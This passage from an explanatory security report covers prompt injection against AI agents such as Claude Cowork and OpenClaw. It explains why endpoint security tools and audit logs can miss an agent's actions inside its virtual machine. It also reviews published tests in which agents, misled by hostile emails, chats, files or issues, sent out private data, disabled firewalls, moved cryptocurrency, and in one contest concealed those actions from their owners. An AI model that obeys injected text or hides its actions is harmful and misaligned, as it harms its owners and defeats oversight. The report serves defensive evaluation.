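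So if the bookkeeper has connected an email account, an injected instruction might get Claude to email an invoice even if the allowlist is empty. Isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but Anthropic warns that it "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". Requiring approval for the email connector's actions is more useful here. On company plans, members must approve a connector's write tools for each task unless an administrator relaxes the setting. In the government edition, sending email through the Microsoft 365 connector always requires approval.

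### What company security tools can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to check running programs for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single opaque process, so the isolation that keeps Claude away from the rest of the computer also prevents the company's security tools from monitoring what Claude's code does.

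Companies had few alternatives at first. They could collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an earlier help page, said that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warned that someone could connect a folder of student records by mistake and have Cowork process them with "no audit trail and no organizational visibility".

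Other agents have the same problem. In *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), Corde said that conventional EDR tools can't see activity inside agent platforms. SentinelOne sells security software and benefits from that argument, but Anthropic has conceded the point about its own product.

Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps by adding Cowork sessions to the Compliance API and offering companies a live stream of events. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream records each tool Claude calls, whether the call succeeded, and whether a person approved it. By default, current versions omit the text of prompts and the inputs to tools. This protects staff privacy, but an investigator may see that Claude ran a command without learning what the command was. Administrators can turn on fuller records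 for most sessions that start in the desktop app.

For local sessions, a company can now run its endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensor inside the virtual machine. The feature is in beta on macOS and Windows. Frontier's *CrowdStrike Moves Security Inside Anthropic Claude Cowork* (2026) reported one such product in November. The sensor sends its findings to the console that the company's security staff already use.

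Live monitoring might still have missed the January leak. Cowork contacts Anthropic's API throughout a normal session, so another connection to the same address would have attracted little attention. Anthropic likewise says that logs in a case like this show only "a successful, authorized API call". The sensor would help more against code that starts unfamiliar programs or tries to take control of the virtual machine.

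The EDR sensor doesn't cover cloud sessions, which run entirely outside the company's computers, so a company that relies on EDR would have to keep Cowork local. Enterprise plans leave cloud sessions off until an owner enables them, but on Team plans an owner has to turn them off.

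## Tests of how often injected instructions succeed

In the January leak from Cowork, Claude followed a stranger's instructions and the network rule allowed the upload. If models almost never followed such instructions, the faulty rule would rarely have mattered. In 2026 tests, success rates for injected instructions range from none of 720 attempts to every attempt made in a group chat. Much of that variation comes from differences in how much freedom the attackers had, how success was counted and which controls were switched on.

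### OpenClaw on a live server

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked a real OpenClaw installation, version 2026.3.24, on a rented server. The assistant could run shell commands and had working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, fictional personal files, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

The attacker had five goals: emailing out wallet files, turning off the firewall, running an untrusted script, forwarding a summary of the inbox, or transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the hostile text influenced the agent and the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The researchers used a language model to judge each record and also checked for real effects such as sent emails and transactions. The 169 cases were fixed, so the attacker couldn't revise an attack that had failed.

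| Source of the hostile content | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
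| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chat | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

The last row, calculated from the other counts, considerably changes the interpretation of the results. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. The researchers had set the group policy to open, so any member could address the assistant, even from an account that had never paired with it. OpenClaw gave the model each member's message with the role "user", the same role it gives the owner's messages.

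The group-chat result therefore mostly measures what happens without a sender allowlist. OpenClaw presented a stranger's request to the model as a legitimate one, so the attack didn't depend on the model treating text in a document as a request. An allowlist would have stopped those messages from starting the agent, although Zhao and colleagues didn't rerun the test with one. They describe the open policy as OpenClaw's default, whereas OpenClaw's documentation gives the allowlist as the default for groups.

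In the repository cases, the harmful code ran when the agent loaded a package, so a model could cause the damage without following any written instruction. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a sandbox seems a better defence against such attacks than a more sceptical model.

Zhao and colleagues then added two checks and reran the attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex. One check searched text for known injection patterns before the model read it. The other applied fixed rules to allow each tool call, block it or hold it for a person's approval. The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the rules held 8 of 899 tool calls and blocked one.

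The conditions favoured the defence. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for resources in their own test environment, such as the wallet, and tried the defence with only one model. They also counted a call as stopped if it was held for approval, but most of the 1,053 developers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command when they saw one. Still, an owner could reasonably copy the approach for a few things whose loss would be serious. It would interrupt them more than 1% of the time if their daily work involved those things.

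### An approval layer without approvers

Shan, Xin and colleagues tested a more general defence in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (March 2026). They ran OpenClaw on a Mac with six models and 47 attack scenarios, allowing up to three conversation turns per scenario. Many scenarios were direct requests, such as asking the agent to open a system file, and only some involved hostile text in a document. They counted the defence as successful if the model refused or the software blocked the action.

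The researchers tested each model without their added layer and then with it. The layer let known-safe commands through, checked other tool calls against patterns of risky behaviour, and required human approval for anything of medium risk or higher.

| Model | Attacks stopped without the layer | With the layer | Remaining attacks the layer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of 8 |
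| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

Altogether, the layer stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that the models had let through (about 12%). The choice of model mattered much more than the layer. General patterns miss commands that an attacker has encoded or split into innocent-looking parts. This probably explains most of the gap between this result and the zero in LivePI, where the rules fitted the attacks.

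Shan and colleagues separately analysed one indirect injection, in which an agent had to summarise a file that contained instructions to send out private settings. Claude and Qwen refused to follow the instructions with or without the layer. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed them in both cases, so the approval rule did not stop the attack on these models.

No one answered the approval prompts in these tests, and the researchers list a trial with human operators as future work. Their figures therefore measure how often the software recognised that it should ask for approval. Real approvers would sometimes say yes, so the share of attacks stopped could only be lower.

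Without the layer, the six models had an average defence rate of about 45% across all 47 scenarios. Zheng and colleagues cite this study for an average of 17% across all 47, but that figure is the average for attempts to escape a sandbox. The "sandbox" was just a designated folder, and in the tests without the layer, the software logged attempts to leave it but didn't block them. The 17% reflects how seldom models refuse to open a file outside that folder. It isn't evidence against OpenClaw's optional container, which enforces its limits outside the model.

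### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Tests with fixed attacks don't measure what people would do if they could keep experimenting. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with $40,000 in prizes, in partnership with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

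The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used online tools, worked on code or operated a graphical interface. Contestants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They saw the agent's reply and could try again before submitting an attack for judging. But they could insert text at only one place in one source, and the agent then had a single turn, so nobody could manipulate it gradually. The contest tested models without the approval prompts and sandboxes of a finished product.

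In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and kept the agent's final answer from revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and Google have since released several newer models, so these rates describe models available in late 2025.

The concealment rule makes sense for studying deception, but it lowers the reported success rates by excluding harmful actions that the agent did not hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The most resistant models carried it out in 1% to 3% of attempts. If an agent has sent its owner's money to a stranger, an honest summary helps only if the owner can get the money back. The rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, is therefore a better guide to how much access controls have to stop.

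Opus 4.5 also looks less secure when the results are counted by scenario. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against it in 37 scenarios and succeeded in 13 of them. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, and contestants showed little sign of running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers seldom know so much about an agent's conversation. That is fair for a stranger sending one email, but less reassuring for a popular coding agent, because an attacker can install it and study it for as long as they like.

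### From one attempt to a hundred

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and around 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can change the attack after each failure. The tests are from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which came out of an earlier contest. These rates measure the model's own resistance and don't account for any limits on what the agent can reach.

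If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and 100 attempts, this is about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, which seems odd for an attacker who learns from failure.

Rounding could account for the whole difference. Any true rate between 0.05% and 0.15% would round to 0.1%, and that range gives results from about 5% to 14% after 100 attempts. A true rate of 0.055% would give 5.4%.

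Scenarios of unequal difficulty would also lower the figure. According to hugobowne, in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Gray Swan used 19 scenarios when it tested another Claude model on this benchmark. Suppose Opus 4.7 faced the same number and was vulnerable in only one or two of them:

| Assumption | Average for one attempt | After 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios at 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
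| All scenarios at 0.055% | 0.055%, reported as 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Two of 19 at 0.95%, the rest at zero | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| One of 19 at 1.9%, the rest at zero | 0.1% | 4.5% |

In the last row, the attacker would break the one weak scenario 85% of the time and never break the other 18. The average would understate the risk for an owner whose setup resembled the weak scenario. Adaptation should raise the figure, so the reported 5% to 6% may combine all these effects, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate them.

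An older result shows that differences between scenarios can greatly affect success rates over repeated attempts. The Decoder reported that in another Gray Swan test, strong attacks beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Rounding can't explain the gap, so attacks must have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded early in others.

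### No successes in 720 attempts

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It wrote 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if it caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out private data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models in the results, and finalized them before the test.

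The counts below follow from the published percentages, assuming that Trajectory Labs ran all 720 attempts against each model in each mode:

| Model and mode | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, permission prompts bypassed | 0.09% | 2 of 2,160 |
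| The same Claude models, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |

The Claude results are weak evidence that auto mode prevents attacks, because the models resisted all but about two even without any review of their actions, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review helps, since successful attacks fell by more than two-thirds. However, Full Access may also have removed limits other than the reviewer, so the reviewer may not account for the entire fall.

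Three things weaken the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting but the Claude models on "high". Trajectory Labs also gave both products its own browser tools, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for attacks like these is unlikely to be above 0.42%, assuming the attempts were independent. A rate that high would produce no successes only about 5% of the time. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts. Earlier models' rates of several percent are well above it.

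A rate of 0.42% would still give an attacker with 100 independent tries about a 34% chance of success. The test's attempts weren't really independent, because each scenario ran ten times. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add little information and the test amounts to 72 trials. The results would then be compatible with a weakness in as many as 4% of similar scenarios. Pooling the results for the three Claude models doesn't help much, since they all faced the same attacks.

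The calculation covers only attacks drawn from the same source. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Johann Rehberger's August attack on Opus 5 in auto mode worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but they do show that the rate for this attack is well above zero.

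Both results can be right. Trajectory Labs measured how the models handled a varied set of attacks tuned against an older model, while Rehberger looked for a single attack that worked on the current product, as an attacker would.

### What a persistent attacker adds

A persistent attacker can reuse an attack that works, and can also pick the setting where the agent is weakest. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, but in a graphical interface they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

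Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks can fail badly once an attacker studies them. OpenClaw warns that published success rates against leading defences exceed 80% after attackers adapt. An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. At a 0.1% success rate, someone who sends the same email to 1,000 owners' assistants has about a 63% chance of fooling at least one, and no owner would notice repeated attempts.

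The choice of attacks and safeguards can change the result for a single model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, gives an attack success rate of 3.70% in a browser test without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios with the protections in Anthropic's own software. The article also gives a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

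Coding agents did much worse in a July 2026 test that presented the hostile text as the job to be done. Singh, Yang and Chen gave Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop malicious issues (bug reports and requests filed on a software project). Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests*, reports that the issues got past every safeguard in 66.5% of 4,176 runs, and that the rate for Codex Desktop was 79.2%. Vaughan also reports that none of the refusals came from defences in the agents' own software.

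That rate isn't directly comparable with Trajectory Labs' zero. When a developer assigns a stranger's issue to an agent, the issue's text becomes the user's request, much as the pasted prompt did in Anthropic's phishing exercise. A reviewer that checks whether actions match the user's request then has little reason to object. A sandbox wouldn't help if the issue asked only for a harmful change to the project's own code, so somebody has to read the change before using it.

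The strongest models have continued to do best in newer results. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. The AI company Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that Gray Swan had repeated its contest through 2026, most recently in August. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections against agent products that people use. Such a contest could produce better evidence about approvals and sandboxes than another test of models alone.

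### Why small local models need separate tests

Some owners run a small model on their own computer to save money or keep their email private. The results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 don't show that such a model would resist the same attacks. Even the downloadable models in Gray Swan's contest were far too large for an ordinary laptop. One of them, Qwen3 VL, has 235 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

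Those large models were already much easier to fool than Claude. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks from the contest and tried them on every model. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. Of the 44 that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that gets past a leading model will therefore often work on weaker models too, and an owner can't assume that weaker models share the leading model's defences.

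OpenClaw takes the contest as a reason to choose the most capable model in a family, because Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than Haiku 4.5. That is sensible advice for choosing among those three, but more capable models aren't always more resistant. In Anthropic's July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. Across companies, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to injection. Training against injection probably matters more than general ability.

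Protection also depends on the software around the model. An owner who connects OpenClaw to a Claude model gets the benefit of the model's training but not the protections of Claude Code's auto mode, and an owner who uses a local model gets neither.

OpenClaw advises against using small or old models for agents that have tools or read untrusted mail. For owners who must use one, OpenClaw recommends read-only tools, a sandbox for every session, very limited file access, and no web tools unless the owner tightly controls what the agent reads. It considers a small model usually fine for a chat assistant that has no tools and receives only trusted input.
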